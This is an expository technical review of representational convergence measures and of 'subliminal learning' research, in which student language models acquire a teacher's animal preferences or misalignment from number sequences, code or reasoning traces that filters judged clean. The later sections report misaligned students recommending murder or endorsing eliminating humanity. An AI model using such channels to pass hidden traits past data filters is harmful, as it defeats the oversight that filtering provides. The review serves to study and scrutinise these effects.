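$\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA does not change when a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but it does change when the representation is stretched along one direction. Large inner products dominate the sums, so CKA mostly reflects the broad layout of the data and is insensitive to fine detail.

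Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|X - YQ\|_F$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) turns this into a similarity score, $1 - d/\|Y\|_F$, which equals 1 for a perfect fit. The score doesn't depend on orientation or position, but it does depend on distances and, in this form, on overall scale.

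Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter runs the first network $f$ up to some layer, passes the result through a small trained layer $s$ that can only apply a linear map and a shift, and feeds it into the remaining layers of the second network $g$:

$$F(x) = g_{\text{late}}\big(s(f_{\text{early}}(x))\big)$$

If $F$ performs well, the two representations are compatible up to the map $s$. Stitching does not detect differences that such a map can undo, or information that the second network does not use. Huh and colleagues cite 2015 work that stitched together networks trained on different sets of photographs and found early layers more interchangeable than late ones.

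These measures can disagree about the same pair of models. Suppose two models represent two photographs of dogs and two of lorries as points in a plane:

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog 2 | (1, 0) | (9, 0) |
| Lorry 1 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Lorry 2 | (1, 10) | (9, 10) |

In both models each dog's nearest neighbour is the other dog, and each lorry's is the other lorry, so with $k = 1$ the neighbour score is a perfect 1. But in model A a dog is ten times as far from the nearest lorry as from the other dog, while in model B the two distances are almost equal, at 10 and 9 respectively. CKA is 0.78 and the Procrustes score is 0.41. A stitching layer could turn A's points into B's exactly by stretching the horizontal axis ninefold, so stitching would show no difference. The order of all the distances from smallest to largest is also the same in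 both models, and only their sizes differ.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues argue that much of the reported convergence comes from comparing larger models. One cause is width, the number of coordinates in a representation. In a space with many more dimensions than there are data points, unrelated points are all nearly perpendicular and nearly equally far apart, so any two sets of them have similar kernels. They prove that this inflates CKA even when two models have something in common. If the true CKA is 0.25 and the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows. Width doesn't inflate the neighbour score in this way, because its expected value for unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

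The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 40-layer models give 1,600, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs even if the models' representations are unrelated.

Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and then to repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives the distribution of scores that chance alone produces. If $c$ is the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

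$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right).$$

A score no better than $c$ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes score from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seem to match in which items are close together but not in how close they are. Comparisons of language models with video models showed the same contrast.

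They propose replacing the platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only in their local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker version of the same claim, because networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, as in the example of the dogs and lorries.

### Whether the correction removes too much

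The contrast between CKA and mutual nearest neighbours mixes two differences. CKA covers the whole data set and depends on numerical values, while the neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are neighbours. To separate the two, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, added a measure that covers the whole data set but ignores distances. They connect all the inputs with the network of $n-1$ links that has the smallest total length, known as the minimum spanning tree, and count the links that both models' trees contain:

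$$S(X,Y) = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

They also made stricter versions of this measure and the neighbour score, in which a shared link counts less if its length differs between the two models. They rescale distances to a common unit, then weight each shared link by $\exp(-|\log d_X - \log d_Y|/\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ penalises differences more heavily.

After calibration, the overlap between spanning trees and the overlap between neighbours both still grew with model capacity. Demanding closer agreement on distances weakened both trends. You and colleagues conclude that models converge in which items are related, both locally and across the whole data set, but much less in the distances between them. Their strictest setting, $\tau = 0.0001$, is weak evidence about distances, because a mismatch of 1% reduces a link's weight to almost nothing, and independently trained models could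 hardly be expected to match that closely. The gradual weakening of the trends at looser settings is better evidence that distances converge less.

Shi and colleagues doubt that minimum spanning trees measure anything very global. Every such tree links each point to its nearest neighbour, because a tree without that link could be shortened by swapping it in for a longer one. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the spanning-tree result mostly repeats the finding about neighbours. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number increases with model size.

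They object to how Gröger and colleagues handle the search for the best layer. The CKA that two unrelated layers reach by chance depends on how many directions their activations effectively use, which varies from layer to layer. When the procedure takes the maximum over all layers, the layer with the highest chance level largely determines the correction, even if the best real match is in a different layer. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a chance threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the larger model now looks less aligned.

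Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
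| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the chance threshold, but disappeared or reversed in families where the threshold grew as fast. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

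These results weaken the evidence against global convergence but don't provide strong evidence for it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA came in only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The researchers predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would prevent the reversal in LLaMA-1, but the trend was still −0.88. Even the more robust finding can depend on how the activations are processed, a choice that has little to do with the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing vectors. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the CKA trend went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour agreement from 0.84 to −0.92.

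Unlike the two models of dogs and lorries, real models also disagree about which pairs of items are further apart. If they ranked distances alike and only spaced them differently, a curve relating one model's distances to the other's would account for the mismatch. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 pairs of vision and language models. The curves explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did. The rest of the mismatch was scatter around the curves.

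The number of test images affects the neighbour score too. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that agreement between vision and language models collapses on large test sets and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues, who discuss that study, observed the same fall. With ten neighbours, the typical score dropped from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. But ten neighbours out of 16,384 are much closer together than ten out of 256, so the larger test measures agreement about finer distinctions. The score expected by chance also fell, and by a larger factor, so the measured score rose from about 2.3 times the chance level on the small set to about 14 times on the large one.

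Neighbour agreement between Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds stayed almost constant as the test set grew, while agreement between vision models declined moderately. Models with the same architecture and the same kind of training data thus seem to agree on fine distinctions even when their starting weights differ, while a vision model and a language model do not.

### Similarity before any training

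In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that trained language models were less similar to one another than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if convergence came from learning about the world. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The average CKA between two models was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for untrained versions with random weights. Neighbour agreement was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

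Untrained models know nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their architecture and inputs. All 14 are transformers, which combine information across a text in much the same way. The questions also came from four tests with different formats, and a network with random weights may well place questions in the same format close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but doubts that models and their capacity can fully explain it, because every measured representation also depends on the data used to measure it.

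Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this kind of similarity, because it breaks every connection between the two models' representations, whether from training or from architecture. A calibrated score can therefore be far above chance even if training contributed nothing. To show that two models of the same design have converged through learning, a researcher needs to compare them with untrained models of that design. The untrained models here also had different random weights, so two networks can represent inputs alike without a common random start, even before any learning.

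Usama and Chang infer that training makes models diverge from a common starting point set by their architecture. Their results do not firmly establish this. They did not calibrate CKA for chance, and 800 questions are few for models with thousands of coordinates per layer. This matters less for the neighbour scores, since chance would give only about 0.006. A bigger problem is that the paper's other analyses, which group the questions by difficulty, give a CKA between 0.83 and 0.90 for trained models. The gap between trained and untrained models may therefore depend heavily on which layers and questions are averaged.

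The result also bears less on the comparison between vision and language, because the two networks receive entirely different inputs and random weights seem unlikely to put a picture of an owl and a caption about an owl in corresponding places. Surface features could produce some alignment, for example if crowded pictures tend to have long captions, but they would hardly explain why better language models align more closely with vision models. Even where learning does produce convergence, architecture may limit it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence between models that learn to predict how an environment will change, along with constraints that depend on their architecture.

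### How starting weights can affect distances

Shi and colleagues also give a case in which starting weights affect a representation however much data the network sees. They study a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by a matrix $E$ to get a representation and then by a matrix $W$ to reconstruct the input. With very small training steps, gradient descent keeps the difference $EE^\top - W^\top W$ at its initial value.

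In the simplest version, each matrix is a single number, and the network reconstructs its input perfectly when $we = 1$. Training preserves $e^2 - w^2$. If $e$ and $w$ start out equal and positive, both end at 1. If $e$ starts at 2 and $w$ at 0, the difference stays at 4 and they end at $e \approx 2.06$ and $w \approx 0.49$. Both networks reconstruct their inputs perfectly, but the second network's representation is about twice as large. With many dimensions, the starting weights can stretch each direction by a different amount, which changes the distances between the representations of different inputs.

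In experiments with such autoencoders, Shi and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained from different random weights. Without weight decay, more data did not make the networks converge. None of the 48 pairs at any sample size met their standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. In the one-number version, a slight penalty on $e^2 + w^2$, which favours small weights, pulls both weights to nearly 1 wherever they start.

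All 96 pairs of image classifiers trained with weight decay on 250,000 images agreed on both distances and neighbours. Without weight decay, all 96 still agreed on neighbours, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The starting weights added to the disagreement about distances when the final part of the network trained in very small steps. Starting weights can therefore affect the distances in a trained network even when they barely affect its neighbourhoods.

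### What the hypothesis does not imply

Two models could converge completely in their representations and still have different weights. The hypothesis also covers pairs such as a vision model and a language model, whose weights have no natural correspondence.

Two models with the same kernel could still use different coordinates, since a rotation leaves the kernel unchanged. A direction that represents a concept in one model, or a change to that model's weights, would then have to be translated before it could be used in the other.

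Learned preferences are still further from what the hypothesis covers. A kernel records which inputs a model treats as similar, but the later layers determine what the model does with them. Two models could both represent owls as close to hawks and far from lorries, yet one could name the owl as its favourite animal and the other the dolphin. The argument for convergence depends on pressure from large amounts of data and many tasks, and that pressure does little to make a model prefer one animal to another.

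Usama and Chang's measurements suggest that models can agree about inputs while differing greatly nearer the output. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. A classifier trained on one model was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model's answers would be correct, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the information the classifier relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test.

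Models with identical weights can have different preferences. Before the student in the owl experiment was trained on numbers, it had the same weights as its teacher and would have computed the same representation of any given text. Only the teacher favoured owls at that point, because it had been given an added instruction.

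## The experiments in which models passed on traits through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues define subliminal learning as a student model acquiring a trait from data that is not semantically related to the trait. Text is semantically related to a trait if it mentions the trait or is associated with it. For example, the number 33 is related to France because it is the country's telephone code. They concede that this definition has no sharp boundary.

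### From numbers to a favourite animal

The owl teacher's instruction was a system prompt, which applies to every request. The researchers asked this teacher, and others that favoured different animals or trees, to continue short lists of numbers, and collected 30,000 completions from each. They filtered out the 23% to 38% that broke the required format, leaving only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They then drew 10,000 of each teacher's remaining completions at random, so that every student had the same amount of data.

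After fine-tuning the student on these examples, the researchers asked it for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 200 times each. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. Students also named the other four animals and five trees much more often when the teacher favoured them.

Training on numbers does not produce this shift by itself. A control student, fine-tuned on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano with no system prompt, showed no comparable shift. Students whose teachers favoured a different animal named the target animal no more often than before, and often less.

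The researchers chose the original five animals partly from preliminary runs, which could have favoured animals that happened to work. But they got similar results with 15 animals fixed in advance, and with teachers fine-tuned rather than prompted to prefer an animal. The effect was weaker when they asked for stories or set multiple-choice questions. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred eagles lost four percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the training had not badly damaged the model.

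Preferences also passed through short Python programs. The researchers removed every program that contained the animal's name, then every program in which GPT-4.1 detected even a subtle reference to it.

### Misaligned answers through numbers and reasoning

Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher, meaning one that tends to give harmful or hostile answers, by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. Earlier work had shown that this kind of training can make a model hostile on subjects unrelated to code. The effect is stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1 nano. They also made two control teachers, one trained on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it for educational purposes. All the teachers then continued lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any completion containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as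 666 or 187, the section of the California penal code on murder.

The students, which all started as GPT-4.1, answered eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored each answer for alignment. Almost 10% of the answers from the misaligned teacher's student counted as misaligned, compared with under 1% for the control students and 0% for GPT-4.1 itself. Each question ended with an instruction to write roughly nine more words, one per line, which made the answers look more like the training data. Cloud and colleagues found that this ending increased the effect, so the rate was presumably lower without it.

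The researchers repeated the experiment with reasoning traces, the written working that a model produces before its answer, on school mathematics problems. They discarded traces that led to a wrong answer or that GPT-4.1 judged to suggest misalignment. This removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's output and 23% and 12% of the output from the two control teachers. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, compared with under 1% for the controls. A few of the student's misaligned answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity.

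Reasoning traces are ordinary language, so it is harder to rule out a hint that the filter missed than it is with numbers. GPT-4.1 gave the misaligned teacher's traces almost the same scores as an aligned teacher's. That could mean the traces contained few signs of misalignment, or that GPT-4.1 was poor at finding them. The researchers read borderline traces themselves and found nothing suspicious.

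### Weaker and uneven results in open models

Cloud and colleagues also tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, with every animal that the model already named at least 2% of the time. In Qwen, the rates for the cat, penguin and phoenix rose sharply, but the rates for most animals rose little or fell. In Gemma, the target animal's rate rose by an average of 31% in relative terms, which would take a rate of 10% to about 13%. It fell by 8% after training on ordinary numbers and by 13% after training on numbers from teachers with other favourites.

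Outside researchers have had to work with open models, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the original experiments used. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the general result for Qwen. They too found that the effect reversed for some animals. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Political preferences passed more strongly than animal preferences. The student of a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Gemma showed smaller effects than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost none for animals, actors or politicians.

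Some of this unevenness comes from the training settings. These experiments on open models used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, rank 8 means learning 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in Qwen. A preference for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues had used, and strongly at rank 64. Qwen named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it did so 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32. The system prompt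 had an even larger effect, with the wolf rate at rank 8 reaching 97.9% when the prompt in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT instead of Qwen.

Nief and colleagues call the whole effect an artefact of LoRA, because it disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues later trained all the weights of Pythia-160M and observed transfer.

The failures in open models show that a shared base model is not sufficient to transfer every trait under every training setting. Teacher and student had the same base model in all of these experiments, yet Ministral's students acquired almost nothing, and Nief and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for dolphins in Qwen at any rank they tried. It is unclear whether Ministral would show the effect under better settings, since van der Weijden and colleagues trained it only at rank 8.

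### Training on another model's numbers

Cloud and colleagues tested whether the effect crosses from one model to another by training students on numbers from different teacher models. One experiment covered all 16 combinations of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o as teacher and student, with five runs per combination, each for a different target animal. A second experiment paired GPT-4.1 nano with Qwen2.5-7B and used six animals. Qwen was the student in 48 runs and the teacher in 18.

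Models differ in which animal preferences they transmit, even to copies of themselves. Qwen, for instance, passed on a preference for cats and eagles but not for kangaroos or leopards. The researchers therefore used only animals for which both models in a pair had transmitted a preference to their own copies. Students reliably acquired the preference only from teachers of their own type, except that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also transmitted preferences to each other.

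To explain this exception, Cloud and colleagues cite a podcast interview with Michelle Pokrass, who led the work on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI. According to TubeGraph's notes on the interview, OpenAI gave the standard GPT-4.1 a "mid-train" update but did new pretraining for mini and nano. This suggests that the standard GPT-4.1 was built on an older pretrained model. GPT-4o is the natural candidate, although the notes do not name it.

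| Models | Reliable transfer | Shared | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | Yes | All weights at the start of fine-tuning | The teacher's prompt |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | Yes, both ways | Reportedly a pretrained model | Later training |
| GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o with mini or nano; mini with nano | No | Developer | Pretraining run, and probably size |
| GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B | No | Broad type of architecture | Developer, training data, tokeniser |

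If the account of GPT-4.1's origin is right, this teacher and student shared part of their training but no longer had equal weights when the student's fine-tuning began. Transfer would then not require both to start from the same finished model. Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes equal weights, so it does not directly cover this case.

### The same numbers in a prompt

Cloud and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect the trait by reading the data, as it might if the numbers contained some reference to owls that people overlook. They put the training examples into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt, without any fine-tuning, and then asked for its favourite animal. The examples did not make it name the target animal more often, even when the prompt contained the whole dataset. When they asked a model to identify the hidden trait from the data, it did no better than guessing.

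van der Weijden and colleagues approached the same question with a simple statistical classifier, which they trained to tell a panda teacher's numbers from control numbers. Given one sequence of each kind, it would rank the panda teacher's higher only about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%.

These results are evidence that the numbers contain no overt reference to the animal. They are weaker evidence against a faint pattern that becomes useful only when training adds up small corrections over thousands of examples. In the prompt test, the model reading the numbers had exactly the same weights as the model that wrote them, but it did not pick up the preference. Sharing weights was therefore not enough to pass on the preference without training that changed the student's own weights.

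### Does the failure across models show that initialisation matters?

Cloud and colleagues conclude from the cross-model results that transmission seems to depend on a shared initialisation. This conclusion follows only if the failures to transmit traits are real, initialisation rather than some other difference explains them, and "initialisation" means the same thing in the evidence and the conclusion.

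The failures are less certain than the successes. The researchers marked an average increase as significant if it differed from zero at roughly the 95% level. With $n$ runs whose results have a standard deviation of $s$, the average must exceed

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a constant that depends on the number of runs. For five runs this comes to $1.24s$. If results typically varied by 10 percentage points, the test would miss an average increase of 12 points.

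Averaging over animals can also hide an effect that occurs for only one of them. Suppose that one of the five animals rises by 30 points and the others don't move. The average is 6 points and the standard deviation 13.4, which gives a $t$ value of 1.0, below the 2.78 needed. Yet if the preference for that one animal passed reliably, this would refute the claim that a shared start is necessary.

The comparison with Qwen is more sensitive. The threshold falls to $0.29s$ with 48 runs and $0.50s$ with 18. These thresholds assume independent runs, but the runs come from only six animals. If runs with the same animal give mostly the same result, the threshold is closer to $1.05s$, the value for six runs. Nief and colleagues found that in Qwen, the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers affected transfer much more than the training seed, so repeated training on one set of numbers can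 make the results look more precise than they are. Cloud and colleagues found that their main effect held on newly generated datasets.

The comparison included only animals that each model had already transmitted to its own copies, so the same-model results were likely to be positive. This was a sensible precaution, because otherwise a failure could simply mean that the student could not learn that animal from numbers at all. But it makes the gap between same-model and cross-model transfer larger than it would be for animals chosen at random. It also does not guarantee good settings for the cross-model runs, since an animal that passes between copies at one LoRA rank might need another rank to pass between different models.

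Even if every failure is genuine, the experiments do not show that different initialisations caused them, because no pair of models differed only in their starting weights. Qwen reads each digit of a number separately, while OpenAI's recent models, including GPT-4.1 nano, treat up to three digits as one token. The tokeniser cannot explain the failures among GPT-4.1, mini and nano, which all use the same one, but these models probably differ in size and in the details of their architecture, and OpenAI has not published their training data. If GPT-4.1 continued from GPT-4o's pretrained weights, those two models also share an architecture, a size and most of their training text, and any of these could explain why they transmit to each other when the rest do not.

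The type of data may also matter. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes later work in which natural-language text carried a trait between architectures. That work suggested that the earlier failures were partly due to the number format. Tang and colleagues then found transfer through numbers between models with different initial weights, so the earlier failures do not mean that such transfer is always impossible.

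Cloud and colleagues also conclude from the same failures that the signal has no general meaning. They reason that if the numbers referred to owls in a way that any model could interpret, any student should be able to learn from them. This reasoning is persuasive for widely known associations, such as the one between 33 and France. But a signal that means nothing to people can still work across models. As Cloud and colleagues point out, image classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see, and these patterns transfer between unmatched networks. Failure across models is therefore evidence against patterns of this kind too, and a later success would not prove that the data contained references to the trait.

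As for the word "initialisation", the evidence concerns only trained weights, so it cannot show whether the random initial weights matter by themselves.

The stated condition also changed between versions. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect "only occurs when the teacher and student share the same base model". In the *Nature* version of April 2026 they require "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". The evidence for the bracketed words comes from their small digit classifiers, where behavioural cloning allowed a student with different random weights to learn something from its teacher. They did not try behavioural cloning with language models. They thus accept that identical weights are not strictly necessary, at least in a small network. Elsewhere in the *Nature* version, they describe transmission without a shared initialisation as "weak or nonexistent" and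 leave the precise conditions for subliminal learning as an open question.

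## The gradient argument for transfer between models with the same weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that, with one exception, if a student and its teacher start from the same weights, a small step of imitation improves the student on the teacher's loss, whatever inputs the student trains on. A student can pick up a preference for owls in this way from number sequences that never mention owls, because the same weights produce both a model's numbers and its answers about animals.

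### The theorem in steps

Both models start at weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on its own loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, which might be the loss on a set of answers that favour owls:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T = -\nabla \mathcal{L}_T(\theta_0)$$

The student receives inputs $x$ from any source, along with the teacher's outputs for them. It takes one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ on half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

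If the teacher's step is small, its outputs have changed by almost exactly

$$f_{\theta_T}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \approx \varepsilon\, J(x)\,\Delta_T.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each weight. The student is still at $\theta_0$, so this difference is its entire imitation error. Gradient descent turns the error back into a weight change by multiplying it by the transposed table and averaging over the inputs:

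$$\Delta_S \approx \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's is therefore an average of squares, which cannot be negative:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x \big\| J(x)\,\Delta_T \big\|^2 \ge 0$$

$\Delta_T$ is the direction in which $\mathcal{L}_T$ falls fastest, so if the inner product is positive and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the student's step lowers $\mathcal{L}_T$ too.

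Language models usually train with softmax cross-entropy instead of squared error. The square then becomes the variance of the changes in the logits, with each change weighted by its output's probability. This variance cannot be negative either, and it is zero only if every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The proof also covers a student that imitates only some of the teacher's outputs.

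The exception is a teacher whose change has no first-order effect on anything the student imitates. For example, the teacher might change only the weights that feed an output outside the student's loss. The inner product is then zero, and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. Cloud and colleagues expect a zero inner product in practice only if someone designs $\mathcal{L}_T$ to produce it. The theorem also sets no minimum on the improvement, so a student whose step is almost perpendicular to the teacher's may improve too little to measure.

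### An example with one hidden value

A simple example is a network with one adjustable hidden value, $u$, which starts at 1, and two outputs, a trait output of $2u$ and an auxiliary output of $-0.5u$. The teacher's training raises $u$ to 1.2, which changes its trait output from 2.0 to 2.4 and its auxiliary output from −0.5 to −0.6.

The student starts at $u = 1$ and sees only the auxiliary output. Its loss is $\tfrac12(-0.5u + 0.6)^2$, and the gradient at $u = 1$ is $0.1 \times (-0.5) = -0.05$. One step at rate 1 raises $u$ to 1.05, and the trait output rises from 2.0 to 2.1 although the student's loss doesn't include it. The auxiliary output falls as the trait output rises, but this doesn't change the direction of transfer. The weight of −0.5 enters the calculation twice, once in the teacher's change to the auxiliary output and once in the student's gradient, so its sign cancels.

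With more than one hidden value, the student can reduce the teacher's loss while moving away from the trait. Add a second value $v$, let the auxiliary output be $-0.5u + v$, and suppose the teacher's loss pushes both values up by 0.2. The auxiliary output rises by 0.1, and the student's step changes $u$ by −0.05 and $v$ by +0.1. The inner product with the teacher's change is $0.2 \times (-0.05) + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which is positive, as the theorem requires. But the trait output, $2u$, falls from 2.0 to 1.9. Training a teacher to favour owls may likewise change both how it words its answers and which animal it names, and a student could pick up the wording while moving away from the animal. This is one possible reason some animal preferences reversed in Qwen.

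Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, notes that the theorem shows whether transfer can happen but not how much to expect. He proposes predicting the amount from coverage, the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's whole displacement. Coverage is 1 in the example with one hidden value and 0.32 in the example with two. In small digit classifiers trained on 54 kinds of random noise, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the accuracy that students reached. The size of the first step did not predict success, but the fraction of it that pointed in the teacher's direction did, and even small fractions were enough. Accuracy rose from 12% to 54% as coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042.

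### Where the proof uses equal weights

The proof uses the equal weights in two ways. First, the student starts with the same outputs as the untrained teacher, so its error comes only from what the teacher has learned. Second, the two models have the same Jacobian $J$, which is needed for the product $J^\top J$ to yield a square.

Suppose that the student's auxiliary output is $+0.5u$ instead of $-0.5u$, while its trait output is still $2u$. At $u = 1$ its auxiliary output is 0.5 and the trained teacher's is −0.6, so the error is 1.1. One step at rate 1 takes $u$ down to 0.45 and the trait output down to 0.9. Most of this change would have happened without the teacher's training, since an untrained teacher, with an auxiliary output of −0.5, would have taken $u$ to 0.5. Cloud and colleagues show that, in general, when the starting weights differ, the student's update is, to leading order,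 the one it would have made by imitating the untrained teacher.

An experiment with a control student can subtract this large shared part. Here the control's trait output ends at 1.0 and the student's at 0.9, so the teacher's training has moved the trait by −0.1, which is the wrong way. In general, what remains after the subtraction is a step of

$$\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_S(x)^\top J_T(x)\big]\,\Delta_T,$$

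where $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the two models' Jacobians. When these differ, nothing in the proof determines whether the step points towards the teacher's change or away from it. It can still point the right way. If the student's auxiliary output were $-0.4u$, its weights would differ from the teacher's, but its trait output would end at 2.16, compared with 2.08 for its control.

Equal weights are therefore sufficient for transfer in the theorem's setting, but they may not be necessary, because something else the two models share could make their Jacobians similar enough. Transfer does occur without equal weights. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports it between digit classifiers whose hidden layers started from different random weights, and Tang and colleagues report it for language models.

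### A student with relabelled units

A thought experiment based on permutation symmetry shows that transfer does not require the student and teacher to have literally equal weights. Suppose a student starts from the teacher's weights $\theta_0$. Reordering its hidden units, along with all their connections, gives a twin with weights $P\theta_0$, where $P$ is the matrix that does the reordering. The twin produces the same output as the student for every input.

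Now train both on the same teacher outputs in the same order. Reordering the weights reorders the gradient in the same way, so the twin's first step gives

$$P\theta_0 - \alpha P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) = P\big(\theta_0 - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\big).$$

After this step, the twin has the student's new weights, arranged in the twin's order. The same holds for every later step, so apart from rounding errors, the twin's outputs match the student's throughout training and it acquires the trait to the same degree.

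But the twin does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its starting weights differ from the teacher's, and if the reordering is random, it may be about as far from the teacher as a network with a different seed would be. Its steps need not align with the teacher's either. Suppose the teacher's training mainly changes the unit in position 1. The student also changes position 1, but the twin has that unit in position 2 and changes it there, so its step is perpendicular to the teacher's. The relevant condition is therefore that the weights match after some relabelling of the units. This rules out only the most literal version of the claim that a shared start is necessary, because two independently drawn sets of random weights are not reorderings of each other.

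Rotating a transformer's residual stream gives another kind of twin. Under plain gradient descent, it also learns exactly as the original does, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles in weight space. Stretching the weights can change how fast a model learns the trait, even if its initial outputs stay the same. For example, a student that stores $w = 2u$ instead of $u$ and halves it before use starts with the same outputs as the student in the one-value example. But one step at learning rate 1 takes $w$ from 2 to 2.025 and the trait output from 2.0 to only 2.025.

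### How practice departs from the theorem

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Their students take many steps, train on sampled outputs instead of full sets of logits, and receive only the samples that pass a filter.

The teacher also moves further than the theorem allows. Madl compared the student's first step with the step that the linear approximation predicts from the teacher's displacement. The cosine between them was 0.98 for small displacements and fell to 0.87 as the teacher trained for longer. The approximation is therefore still fairly good when the teacher is fine-tuned only briefly, at least in small networks.

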